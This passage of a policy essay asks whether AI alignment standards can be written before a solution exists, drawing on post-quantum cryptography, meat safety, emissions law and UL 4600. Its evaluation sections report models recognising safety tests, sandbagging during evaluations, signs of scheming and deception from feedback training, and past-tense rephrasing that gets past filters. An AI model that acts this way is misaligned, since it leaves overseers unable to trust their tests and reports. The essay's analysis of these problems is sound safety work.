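The submissions and their working code were public, and anybody could attack them. Researchers broke several within weeks. NIST organised the discussion around public conferences, and its *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists six between April 2018 and September 2025.

Researchers found some of the worst flaws late in the process. In February 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens published an attack on Rainbow, one of the seven finalists. The attack recovered a secret key for the smallest version in a little over two days on a laptop. On 5 July NIST named SIKE as one of four methods worth further study. By the end of the month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had broken its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core, using a theorem from 1997 that specialists in the method had overlooked.

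Both schemes had survived more than four years of organised attack. They are fair evidence that standards should wait for experience, since a faster process might have standardised Rainbow. But the programme gave many people a reason to attack these schemes before banks and governments relied on them.

NIST (2024) urged administrators to start moving to the first three standards as soon as possible. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures. NIST had selected the method behind ML-KEM in 2022, and Google, Apple and the messaging service Signal had deployed versions of it without waiting for the standard. The standard and the practice therefore developed together, much as with the V.90 modem, except that here the standards agency had started the process.

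### What happened to the standards in 2026

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattice problems. In simplified form, the public key contains a table of numbers **A** and a list **b**, where

**b** = **A** × **s** + **e** (mod *q*).

The list **s** is the secret, **e** is a list of small random errors, and "mod *q*" means that the arithmetic wraps around like a clock. Ordinary algebra would reveal **s** if there were no errors, but the errors make every known attack take far too long. To save space, designers build **A** from repeating algebraic blocks of size *n* = 256, and they increase security by increasing *k*, the number of blocks.

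On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack that exploits this repeating structure. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models produced the research. Anthropic had shared drafts two weeks earlier with the US government and independent cryptographers. Several of these cryptographers later joined the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 specialists, which also published its own assessment on 30 November.

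CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the result matters in theory but does not break the standards. If *k* stays fixed while *n* grows, the attack's running time is roughly *n* raised to a power proportional to log *n*. This grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected, so bigger blocks would add less protection against quantum computers than they thought. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and raise *k* instead. At those sizes, the new attack needs far more computation than older attacks that are already infeasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall well short of breaking the smallest versions. In *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough* (Shao, 2026), group member Noah Stephens-Davidowitz describes the necessary machine as "a computer much larger than the observable universe".

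CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will matter in practice. It still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency similarly told operators of national security systems to speed up their move. Civilian federal agencies have a deadline of 2031, according to *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026).

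NIST had prepared for this kind of surprise. SLH-DSA does not use lattices. Neither does HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, but SecurityWeek reported when NIST selected it that the final standard was planned for 2027. NIST also began looking for more signature methods in 2022, partly to reduce its dependence on lattices (The Quantum Insider, *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round*, 2026). The current round of that search began in May 2026 and should take about two years, so some of the alternatives will arrive late. CIRG wants NIST and other bodies to prioritize more varied designs, even if they are less efficient.

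The consolidated results in a standard can therefore come into doubt after publication. Any standard carries this risk, and waiting for more practice would not have removed it. Companies could have used ML-KEM for twenty years without trouble and learned nothing about this attack, which came from new mathematics.

### Could alignment researchers do the same?

NIST's programme depended on conditions that do not all hold for alignment. The hardest to reproduce is probably an agreed definition of success. Cryptographers had settled on theirs, the guessing game, by the early 1990s, about 25 years before NIST's call. The referee in that game only needs to check whether the attacker guessed correctly. A referee for alignment would need to know what the developers and users intended in every situation the system might meet, including ones they never thought about.

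A committee could define a narrower game by fixing a list of dangerous instructions, such as recipes for nerve agents, and asking whether any outsider can get a model to reveal them within a given number of attempts. That would be a reasonable subject for a contest like NIST's. But a model could win and still pursue goals of its own, so the contest would cover misuse by outsiders and leave out most of alignment.

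Public attack worked in cryptography because anyone could check a break. When Castryck and Decru announced theirs, other researchers could run the program and recover the secret key. Alignment researchers can similarly show that a model misbehaves, and a clear demonstration ought to count against the method that trained it. But passing tests is much weaker evidence for a training method if the model can recognise a test, because it could behave differently when it isn't being tested. Years of failed attacks are real evidence for an encryption scheme because it works the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

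The attackers also had the complete designs. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, mostly keep the inner workings of those models secret. They have commercial reasons for this, but publishing a dangerous model so that outsiders can probe it would also make it available to everyone else. An organiser could give chosen experts private access instead, but that would exclude capable people the organiser didn't think to choose, whereas Castryck and Decru didn't need to be selected.

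Cryptographers also had time to prepare. Shor published his result 22 years before NIST's call, and NIST took almost eight more to publish standards. Throughout that period, no quantum computer could break the encryption in use, though the NSA pointed out that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. The proposed schemes also changed little while people attacked them. AI developers replace their models within months, so eight years is a very long time in AI, and a training method that works on one generation might fail on the next. A contest could compare methods rather than models, but the organisers would have to repeat the tests as capabilities grew.

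An AI contest would find a trusted organiser more easily than it would find entrants. NIST had already run open contests for AES and for a newer hash function, a tool that condenses data into a short fingerprint. In 2006 it had also published a random-number generator that many cryptographers came to believe contained an NSA back door, and it withdrew its support in 2014. An open process let people work with NIST without relying on its assurances, and an AI contest could use the same approach. But academics designed many of the cryptographic candidates with little more than time and ordinary computers, whereas few people outside the large companies can train a model anywhere near the frontier.

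Cryptographers can also replace a scheme that fails. CIRG advises engineers to design systems so that schemes can be replaced quickly, which is feasible because encryption is a separate component with a fixed function. Alignment, however, comes from the way developers train the whole model. If an alignment method turned out to be flawed, they might have to retrain every model that used it, and by then some of those models could have done serious damage.

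The case for a contest is stronger in 2026 because AI models can now find attacks that human specialists missed, so organisers would have far more capable testers than NIST had in 2017. CIRG asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. Alignment researchers could use the same kind of report. It would help most with problems where somebody can check the answer, since a model that reports finding no fault in another model may itself be unreliable.

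### A usual pattern with exceptions

The first premise describes well what standards bodies normally do, and Roberts and Ziosi would even limit the traditional bodies to "trailing-edge" work. But standards don't have to follow existing practice. NIST started with a problem and a definition of success, and the standard came out of the search for a solution.

A critic can make the weaker claim that before a committee can standardise a solution, it needs a test for recognising one, and rivals must accept that test. The cryptography example doesn't refute this claim, which is a more serious problem for alignment than the original premise. Somebody might invent a good alignment method next year, but without an accepted test, a committee might be unable to tell it from the others.

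The repaired premise also changes which AI safety standards should wait. It gives no reason to hold back a standard on a problem where failure is easy to demonstrate, even if every current method fails. It applies only to standards that contain a solution, as ML-KEM does. A committee that asks developers for evidence, or for a way to shut a system down, needs to agree on what would count as evidence or as a shutdown, which is often easier than agreeing on a solution.

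## Which AI safety practices are developed and which are not

AI safety practices range from writing a glossary to training a model in a particular way, and some are much more developed than others. This complicates the objection's second premise, that the long-term safety problems have no best practice for a committee to write down.

AI safety practice has five layers: shared terms, measurement, organisational process, risk thresholds and technical methods. Suppose a committee wants to reduce the risk that a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon. It needs terms for the risk that companies agree on, and a way to measure how much help a model gives. Somebody in each company has to run the tests and have the authority to stop a release. The company must also decide how much help is too much, and it needs technical methods that keep the model below that level.

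### Shared terms

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares international risk standards with five companies' frontier safety frameworks, which are the developers' published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. The researchers found that the standards' vocabulary was mature after decades of use in high-stakes industries, but that the developers often left basic matters unstated, including what they meant by "risk". ISO's current vocabulary for risk management, ISO 31073, dates from 2022.

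The word "risk" has at least three meanings. ISO 31073 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a company that thinks only of its own objectives may overlook harm to strangers. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for committees that deal with safety, defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Some AI developers use a third meaning, marginal risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes this as the amount a new model adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. If a rival's model already explains how to grow a pathogen, a second model that does so has almost no marginal risk, even though the danger remains just as great. A standard could remove this confusion now by requiring developers to state which meaning they use.

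Names for newly noticed behaviour are less settled. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. Six days later, OpenAI revised the names and substance of a section on "verbalized metagaming", its term for a model reasoning about how it will be graded. ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary standard, is four years older than the card. A standards committee that had adopted OpenAI's wording on the day of publication would have had to amend it within a week.

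### Measurement

Large developers now routinely test their models before release. Some of the tests are benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of tasks. Dangerous-capability evaluations test for a particular skill, such as breaking into a computer network. In red-teaming, people or other AI systems attack the model as a hostile user would. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has separate sections on biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and the ability to improve AI itself. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, also test leading models. The British institute gives away Inspect, its software for running such tests, so others can repeat its methods.

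Good benchmark scores do not guarantee good behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Many benchmarks also use multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer by a shortcut without having the skill being tested.

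Even perfectly realistic tests can't rule out rare failures. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So after 10,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the model fails in fewer than about 3 tasks in 10,000. At a million tasks a day, that could mean about 300 failures daily. People might accept this rate for wrong restaurant addresses but not for help with weapons.

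The calculation also depends on the model behaving in tests as it does in deployment, which has become doubtful. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that in safety tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 made comments showing awareness of the test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenarios were strange. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but called the result an "urgent sign that our evaluation scenarios need to be made more realistic". In September 2026, OpenAI similarly warned that the absence of observed failures in GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings", and told readers to weigh it alongside the company's findings on whether the model recognised tests.

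Counting a model's comments about being tested probably underestimates how often it recognises a test, since it may not mention it. A developer could also lower the count by training the model not to comment, which would leave testers worse informed. Some automated tests let the testing model rewind a conversation when the tested model refuses or shows that it has recognised the test. This produces more usable transcripts, but it doesn't catch a model that recognises the test without saying so.

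Tests are much better at showing that an AI model has a skill than at showing that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a well-defended test network, it has the skill to do so. A failure to break in is weaker evidence that it lacks the skill, because models in experiments have deliberately underperformed during evaluations, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging.

A committee could standardise how developers run and report tests: which version of the model they used, which tools it had, how many attempts they allowed and how they checked whether it could tell it was being tested. It could not yet name a test that only an aligned model would pass.

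### Organisational process

Standards bodies have the most experience with process. They have published ISO/IEC 42001 and the European quality management standard for AI, and frontier developers have built similar arrangements. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who decides, with the chief executive, whether certain safety measures are sufficient. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees the work.

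General risk standards and AI developers' safety frameworks have different gaps. The standards make top management responsible, separate managing risk from overseeing it, and require enough staff and money. Ziosi and colleagues found that most developers' frameworks were vague about resources or omitted them. But several developers had procedures for reporting serious incidents, which the general standards do not explicitly cover, and some brought in outsiders to stress-test their models, which risk standards rarely mention. A standards committee could combine the practices from both without new science.

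Many companies have written down such processes. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated frontier safety frameworks, according to Bengio and colleagues, and at least 20 developers have reported publicly on their risk management under a voluntary G7 scheme. It is hard to tell whether the frameworks and reporting make models safer, because most of the frameworks are recent and companies disclose little about how they apply them. In February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues wrote, nobody was carrying out standardised external audits of compliance. They also cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

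A safety practice may not reduce harm even when nearly everyone reports following it. In 2009 researchers reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that adopted a safety checklist, which staff read aloud before and after an operation. Ontario then made hospitals report on their use of checklists. A 2014 study of 101 hospitals there found no significant fall in deaths, although nearly all of them reported using the checklist. One common explanation is that many surgical teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. An AI company could likewise fill in a risk assessment without assessing the risks, and an auditor who checks only that the document exists would not notice.

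### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is the level at which a developer must act, for instance by adding protections or holding a model back. Developers mostly define thresholds by capability because they cannot measure the risk itself. They use similar labels with different meanings. In the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta does not release a model it rates "High", while OpenAI requires safeguards and security controls at its "High" level but does not rule out release. Nvidia scores models from 1 to 5, and xAI uses results on public benchmarks.

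The wording of thresholds can also be vague. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, cites "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase from OpenAI's 2023 framework. Two reasonable people could watch the same test and disagree about whether the model had provided such assistance. The British government had recommended defining thresholds by specific, testable observations, so that observers with the same information would agree.

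Thresholds do lead companies to act. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This description is clearer than the 2023 phrase, though people could still argue about "many" and "well-protected". OpenAI strengthened its protections significantly and released the model, but it judged for itself whether the new protections were enough. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check such a decision before release.

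A failure that would probably destroy an airliner must be extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate this from the failure rates of parts and the number of backups. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for severe harm, and 10,000 tests without a failure would be far too few to show a rate close to one in a billion.

A standard may be useful without setting a numerical risk threshold, however. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not fix the acceptable level. A committee could require the same of AI developers now. Developers would have to explain why they chose their threshold and how their test results relate to the likelihood and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues found that frameworks often leave both implicit.

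Pistillo wants standards bodies to go further and agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model would need before it could do something highly dangerous. For a biological weapon, one such skill might be working out why a laboratory procedure failed. A common list would make different companies' thresholds comparable. But the people writing it would have to foresee how a disaster could happen, which is hard. For example, OpenAI's 2023 framework did not cover scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own goals, and later models showed signs of it.

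As with the error rates of hiring software, people may go on disagreeing about the acceptable level after researchers can measure the capability well.

### Technical methods

Some technical methods limit what a model can do, whatever its goals. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, groups the company's defences by stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Before release, it tests a model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour inside the company. After release, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

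There is reasonable evidence for several of these methods. Bengio and colleagues rate filters on a model's inputs and outputs as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but determined attackers still get past them. One project collected from the public more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. In some cases, attackers only had to rephrase a harmful request in the past tense. Attackers' success rate had been falling but was still relatively high in early 2026.

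Developers therefore use several defences at once. If each of three defences stopped 90% of attacks, and they failed independently, only one attack in 1,000 would get past all three. In practice, the failures are probably related. A request written in code might get past both the model's training and a filter that checks the text, so the second defence would add little.

Methods for giving a model the right goals are less mature. The main one is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model according to people's ratings of its answers. This makes models much more helpful, but a convincing wrong answer earns the same reward as a correct one when raters cannot tell them apart. Bengio and colleagues report that too much of this training can lead models to flatter or deceive people. The problem should grow as models take on work that few people can check.

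Researchers have looked for more direct checks. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations to find out what produces its behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic began using such methods to study whether its models were aware of their situation. The methods rely on simplifying assumptions and can give misleading results. Other researchers try to prove mathematically that a model will meet a safety condition. As of February 2026 these proofs did not work for large models, and they assumed that the model would face the same conditions in use as in testing.

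A committee could write a standard now that describes filters, sandboxes and monitoring, and ways to test each. It could also name human feedback as the usual way to align a model. Human feedback might even meet the definition of best practice, since the most effective known method can still be inadequate. So the second premise may be false if taken literally. A fairer version, which is well supported, is that alignment has no adequate practice for systems whose work people cannot reliably check.

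### What experts agreed on in 2023

An expert survey shows how far agreement on safety practices can exceed the evidence for them. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May. The survey listed 50 practices that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks) might be expected to follow.

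On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed somewhat or strongly with each statement, and only 4.6% disagreed. Agreement reached 98% for several practices, including red-teaming, dangerous-capability evaluations and outside audits of models. The least popular statement, that companies should notify one another before deploying a powerful model, still had more supporters than opponents. About half the respondents worked at AI companies, and on average they agreed more strongly than the academics. The researchers chose the experts themselves and acknowledged that they probably favoured people they knew.

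Companies have since adopted much of the list. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found no public evidence that the leading developers had a board risk committee. OpenAI's board now has a safety and security committee. Dangerous-capability evaluations are now a regular part of frontier safety frameworks, and several developers pay people who report vulnerabilities. Companies have been slower to adopt outside audits, despite 98% support for them.

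These agreement rates show which practices specialists thought wise, but they are not evidence that the practices reduce risk. The statements were short and abstract. Respondents took a median of 11 minutes to complete the survey and were not asked for their reasons. Someone who thought every existing technique inadequate could still have strongly agreed with the statement that companies should use state-of-the-art safety and alignment techniques.

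Red-teaming is an agreed practice, but nobody has established how much it lowers the chance of serious harm. It does find flaws, which developers can then fix. Bengio and colleagues report that the results depend on who is in the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds they run and which tools the model can use. Researchers have also questioned whether the results are reproducible. If a standard simply required red-teaming, a company could comply with a brief test by a small team.

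On 5 May 2023, 21 of the specialists met online to discuss what stood in the way of best practice. They mentioned missing criteria for audits and evaluations, a lack of agreed definitions and the speed of the field. One of their open questions, which still has no accepted answer in late 2026, was how to test "in a falsifiable way whether an AI system is aligned".

### How much of the second premise survives

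A critic can fairly reply that the missing practices matter most. A company could define its terms carefully, appoint a responsible officer, justify its thresholds and still release a model that had recognised every alignment test as a test. Terms and processes only help people act on what they know, so even a well-run company can reach the wrong decision if its measurements are wrong.

Defenders of standards can point out that much of the unfinished work requires agreement rather than new discoveries. Meta and OpenAI could use "High" to mean the same thing, and developers could report how many attempts a red team made, without anyone first solving alignment. Existing tools are also more useful for several severe risks that come from people misusing a model. Testers can often demonstrate that a model gives dangerous help, and filters block many attempts to get it.

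Which reading is more persuasive depends largely on the danger being considered. For misuse, there is plenty to standardise in all five layers. For very capable systems with goals of their own, the gaps are in measurement and technical methods, and thresholds are weak because they depend on the measurements. The objection is about those systems, so its second premise mostly holds, except for the terms and processes around them, which a committee could write down today.

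| Layer | State in late 2026 | Evidence that it works | What a standard could state now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | Mature for risk in general, and unsettled for new model behaviour | Makes results comparable, with no direct effect on risk | Most basic terms, with provisional definitions for the newest ones |
| Measurement | Routine at large developers, with varying methods | Good at showing that a model has a skill, poor at showing that it is safe | How to run and report tests, but no passing score for alignment |
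| Organisational process | Common on paper, with published standards and few outside checks | Limited, because companies disclose little about how they apply it | Nearly all of it |
| Risk thresholds | Common in developers' frameworks, but not comparable between companies | They prompt companies to act, but nobody has shown that the levels are right | How to define and justify a threshold, but not an agreed level of acceptable risk |
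| Technical methods | Filters, monitoring and human feedback in wide use | Fair against misuse, weak for the goals of very capable systems | Descriptions and tests of individual safeguards, but no adequate method of alignment |

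## Requirements that do not depend on a known solution

Standards could be useful even if nobody has an adequate method of alignment, because many useful standards don't specify a method. Meat plants, car makers and geneticists have all worked under rules that left the method out, in some cases because nobody had one ready. Such rules have limits, though, and most of those limits apply to alignment.

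### Means, results and management

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work that they control. A technology-based rule prescribes means, such as the equipment a company must use. A performance-based rule sets a result and lets the company choose how to reach it. A management-based rule, which a standards body would call a process standard, applies at the planning stage. The company must look for hazards, decide what to do about them and check that its plan is working, but it writes the plan itself.

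| Kind of rule | Example for a meat plant | What its author must know |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-based (means) | Cook the meat in this type of oven for this long | Which method works, for companies that operate alike and change slowly |
| Performance-based (results) | Keep salmonella in samples below this level | What result to ask for, and how to measure it or something that closely tracks it |
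| Management-based (process) | Find the stages where contamination can occur, and set and monitor a limit for each | What the rule is meant to achieve, and what a serious plan looks like |

Companies usually know more than governments about how their work causes harm, but they have little reason to act on that knowledge when the harm falls on other people. Coglianese and Lazer ask how a rule-maker can best use that knowledge, and they think the case for management-based rules is strongest where companies differ too much for one method to suit them all and results are too hard to measure.

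American meat safety rules are an example of requirements that do not depend on a known solution. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules that made meat and poultry plants trace every stage of processing, find the points where they could control contamination, set their own limit at each one, and keep records for inspectors. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, cite research that found fewer foodborne illnesses after rules of this kind. They recommend the same approach for AI because AI systems differ so much and change so quickly.

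The meat plants had an advantage over AI developers because people already knew that heat kills bacteria. Whoever writes a management-based rule doesn't need to know the remedy, but someone at the company still has to find one.

The objection's premises therefore count against a technology-based standard for alignment, but not, by themselves, against one that demands a result or a plan.

### A checklist and a common measure

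In 2019, Cihon sketched two AI standards that would not have required a solution to alignment. One was a checklist on which researchers would record, before starting a project, exactly what the system was supposed to do, what they had done to make it robust, and how they would check and control it. He also imagined software that would prevent researchers from training a model until they had answered the questions.

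Cihon called the safety practices of the time "tentative and incomplete". He saw a disregard for safety at numerous laboratories with advanced ambitions, and thought these practices were still better than that, as long as nobody expected too much of them. Later standards could define high-risk projects, set precautions for each level of risk and provide for certification. Inspectors might monitor researchers' use of large amounts of computing hardware in real time.

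The basic checklist's weakness is that it never requires anyone to stop. A researcher can honestly answer "we know of no reliable way to check this" and carry on. A Massachusetts law has a similar gap. It requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to follow the plan.

Coglianese and Crum cite a study that found lower levels of toxic air pollution in states with planning laws, which made companies study their waste. One likely reason is that the companies found ways to save money. AI developers might also benefit from studying their models' risks, since a model that ignores instructions is a bad product. They would gain much less from studying a risk that falls mainly on outsiders, and planning won't find a cheap fix if none exists.

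Cihon also proposed a common measure of what AI systems can do. Governments could use it to decide which systems need precautions, or as a basis for international agreements. He compared it to ISO's standards for measuring greenhouse gas emissions, which help countries track their promises to cut emissions even though the standards contain no remedy for climate change.

He warned that such a standard "cannot come ahead of fundamental research". One of his examples, GLUE, a benchmark that combined nine language tasks, seemed a promising step towards a broad measure in April 2019. Within months, models had beaten the human score and researchers needed a harder test. A committee that had built a standard around GLUE could hardly have published it before the benchmark stopped distinguishing between the best models. A measure of capability also shows only how much damage a system could do, not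 whether it would try.

### Results that products can already reach

Coglianese and Crum think a performance test is still reasonable for AI with a narrow job, such as assisting a car's brakes. US rules require a car travelling at 100 km/h to stop within 70 metres under set conditions. Regulators could set that limit without knowing whether software or a hydraulic valve would control the brakes, and an engineer with a test track can check the result in an afternoon.

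A committee could write similar rules for some of the parts around a large AI model. For example, it might require a filter to block 99% of the requests for help with weapons in a test set. The testers would have to keep the requests secret and replace them often, or developers would tune their filters to the test.

A performance rule for the whole model is much harder to write. A brake only has to slow or stop a vehicle, but people use the same language model to write poems, diagnose illnesses and run other software. Coglianese and Crum point out that the harmful outputs may be too numerous to list, too hard to define, or practically impossible for an outside regulator to monitor. A committee could test a few hundred of them, but it would have little reason to expect the rest to be similar.

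### Forcing technology: the Clean Air Act

A legislature can also demand a result that no product yet delivers. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) uses the term "technology forcing" for a rule that existing technology cannot satisfy. The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required new cars to emit 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. In 1973 Time called this a brave attempt to "legislate into being technology that did not exist".

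Some of the technology did exist. Car makers eventually relied mainly on the catalytic converter, in which exhaust gases react on a metal such as platinum and become less harmful. According to *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), the car industry's own researchers had called converters the most promising approach in 1957. California certified three converters from outside suppliers as practical in 1964, but the car makers met that state's limits by adjusting their engines instead. In 1970, nobody had a converter that met the new limits for 50,000 miles in a mass-produced car. The lead in ordinary petrol also ruined the catalysts.

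The Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grant a year's delay to companies that had tried in good faith and failed. Five companies applied in 1972, and car makers told the agency they could not mass-produce the technology in time. Engelhard, a catalyst maker, disagreed and announced that its converter had met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles, and later for the full 50,000. Ford replied that Engelhard had used specially purified fuel and had not followed the official driving cycle.

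The EPA refused to give car makers a one-year delay, they sued, and a court told the agency to look at the evidence again. In 1973 the agency granted the extra year but set interim emission limits strict enough to encourage the use of catalytic converters. General Motors put them on all its 1975 cars. Congress granted another postponement in 1974, and the EPA granted one more in 1975.

In June 1976, California announced that a Volvo with a new "three-way" converter, which also reduced nitrogen oxides, had met all the original limits. Congress was then debating whether to delay those limits until 1985. The table gives emissions in grams per mile, with model years in brackets.

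| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits for 1970 cars | 4.1 | 34 | None |
| Limits set by the 1970 Act | 0.41 (1975) | 3.4 (1975) | 0.4 (1976) |
| Interim limits for 1975 cars | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Volvo tested in 1976 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.17 |
| Limits after Congress amended the Act in 1977 | 0.41 (1980) | 3.4 (early 1980s) | 1.0 (1981) |

MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* says the programme is generally regarded as a "resounding success". MECA represents companies that make emission controls, so it has an interest in that verdict, and it describes the final limit for nitrogen oxides as "slightly relaxed" when it was two and a half times the original. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* gives a gloomier account, in which companies missed the standards and the authorities moved the deadlines back. Both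 descriptions are fair, because the law's original deadlines were not met, yet cars became far cleaner than they would have been if Congress had waited for the manufacturers to propose a limit.

A standards body probably could not have done this. Chrysler and Ford wanted Congress to freeze the limits for several years, and a consensus committee would have had to overcome their sustained opposition. Even if it had, the companies could have ignored a voluntary standard. Karnofsky noticed a similar pattern in farm animal welfare standards. Those that mostly described common practice had nearly universal support, while the more demanding ones, run by independent charities, attracted fewer companies.

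The policy also depended on companies with a commercial reason to prove the big car makers wrong. Engelhard wanted to sell catalysts, and Volvo wanted to protect its American sales. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the EPA used its hearings and its own technical assessments to judge what was feasible. An AI company that found a better alignment method would have the same incentive to come forward, but it would struggle to prove that the method worked.

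Congress could also correct a badly chosen date. Several more years of dirty exhaust harmed people's lungs, but carmakers could try again with the next model year. If developers missed a legislature's deadline for alignment, postponing it would mean releasing very capable systems that nobody could vouch for. Holding the systems back until someone meets the requirement is the alternative, and it is a much harsher policy than Congress ever applied to cars.

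### Asking for an argument: UL 4600

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. The developer of a driverless taxi might claim that the taxi can operate safely on certain streets at night. The developer would divide that claim into smaller ones, such as that the taxi reliably detects pedestrians, until a test or calculation supported each one. An assessor would then look for gaps in the argument.

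In Arizona in 2018, an automated test car detected a woman crossing a dark road 5.6 seconds before it killed her, but its software could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. The human supervisor was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night.

Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards body, published UL 4600 in April 2020 to set out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. "We're not standardizing the product," Philip Koopman, who helped lead the work, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Underwriters Laboratories says the standard sets no pass mark for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Developers must keep a log of hazards but can use any reasonable method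 to find them. The standard also lists topics to consider, and developers are supposed to add any others their vehicle needs.

The committee had heard the complaint that it was too early for a standard. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, answers that a standard cannot lock in outdated technology if it doesn't prescribe any. It also says new editions were expected every year or two, and Underwriters Laboratories issued editions in 2022 and 2023. The committee was able to agree on what a complete safety argument should contain while companies were still working out how to build the cars.

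In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska applied UL 4600 to a train of their own design as a thought experiment. They concluded that a freight train, metro train or tram could pass, but a high-speed train could not, because they found no evidence that any system could reliably detect obstacles at more than 120 km/h. This is encouraging for the safety-case approach, because the standard sets no speed limit, yet applying it still ruled out the train that lacked evidence of reliable obstacle detection.

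A safety case for a frontier AI model could fail in the same informative way. It would probably rest on a claim that the model behaves in use as it does in tests, and developers have little evidence for that if the model can recognise a test. An assessor could reject the case, but UL 4600 would not guarantee this. It requires an independent assessor but allows the company to employ that person. The assessor mainly checks that the argument is complete and that each claim can be traced to its evidence, which does not establish that the argument is correct.

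People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but a public review found in 2009 that the people responsible for it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long, and had left many hazards unresolved. An AI company with a finished model and a launch date would be under at least as much pressure to conclude that the model was safe.

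### Permission with a condition: recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a new disease, although nobody knew how likely this was. In July 1974 a group of prominent researchers asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. The following February, 150 people met at Asilomar in California and concluded that most of the work could go ahead with precautions that matched the suspected danger.

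The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, released its guidelines for recombinant DNA research on 23 June 1976. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, they assigned each type of experiment levels of physical containment, such as sealed cabinets, and biological containment. Biological containment meant growing the DNA in an organism too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Some experiments required a specially weakened organism that the NIH had certified.

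Certification depended on meeting a numerical limit. *Appendix I*, from a later edition of the guidelines, still contains one such limit for viruses that carry DNA into bacteria. No more than one virus particle in 100 million may pass on the inserted DNA under conditions that imitate the outside world, and scientists could test this by counting.

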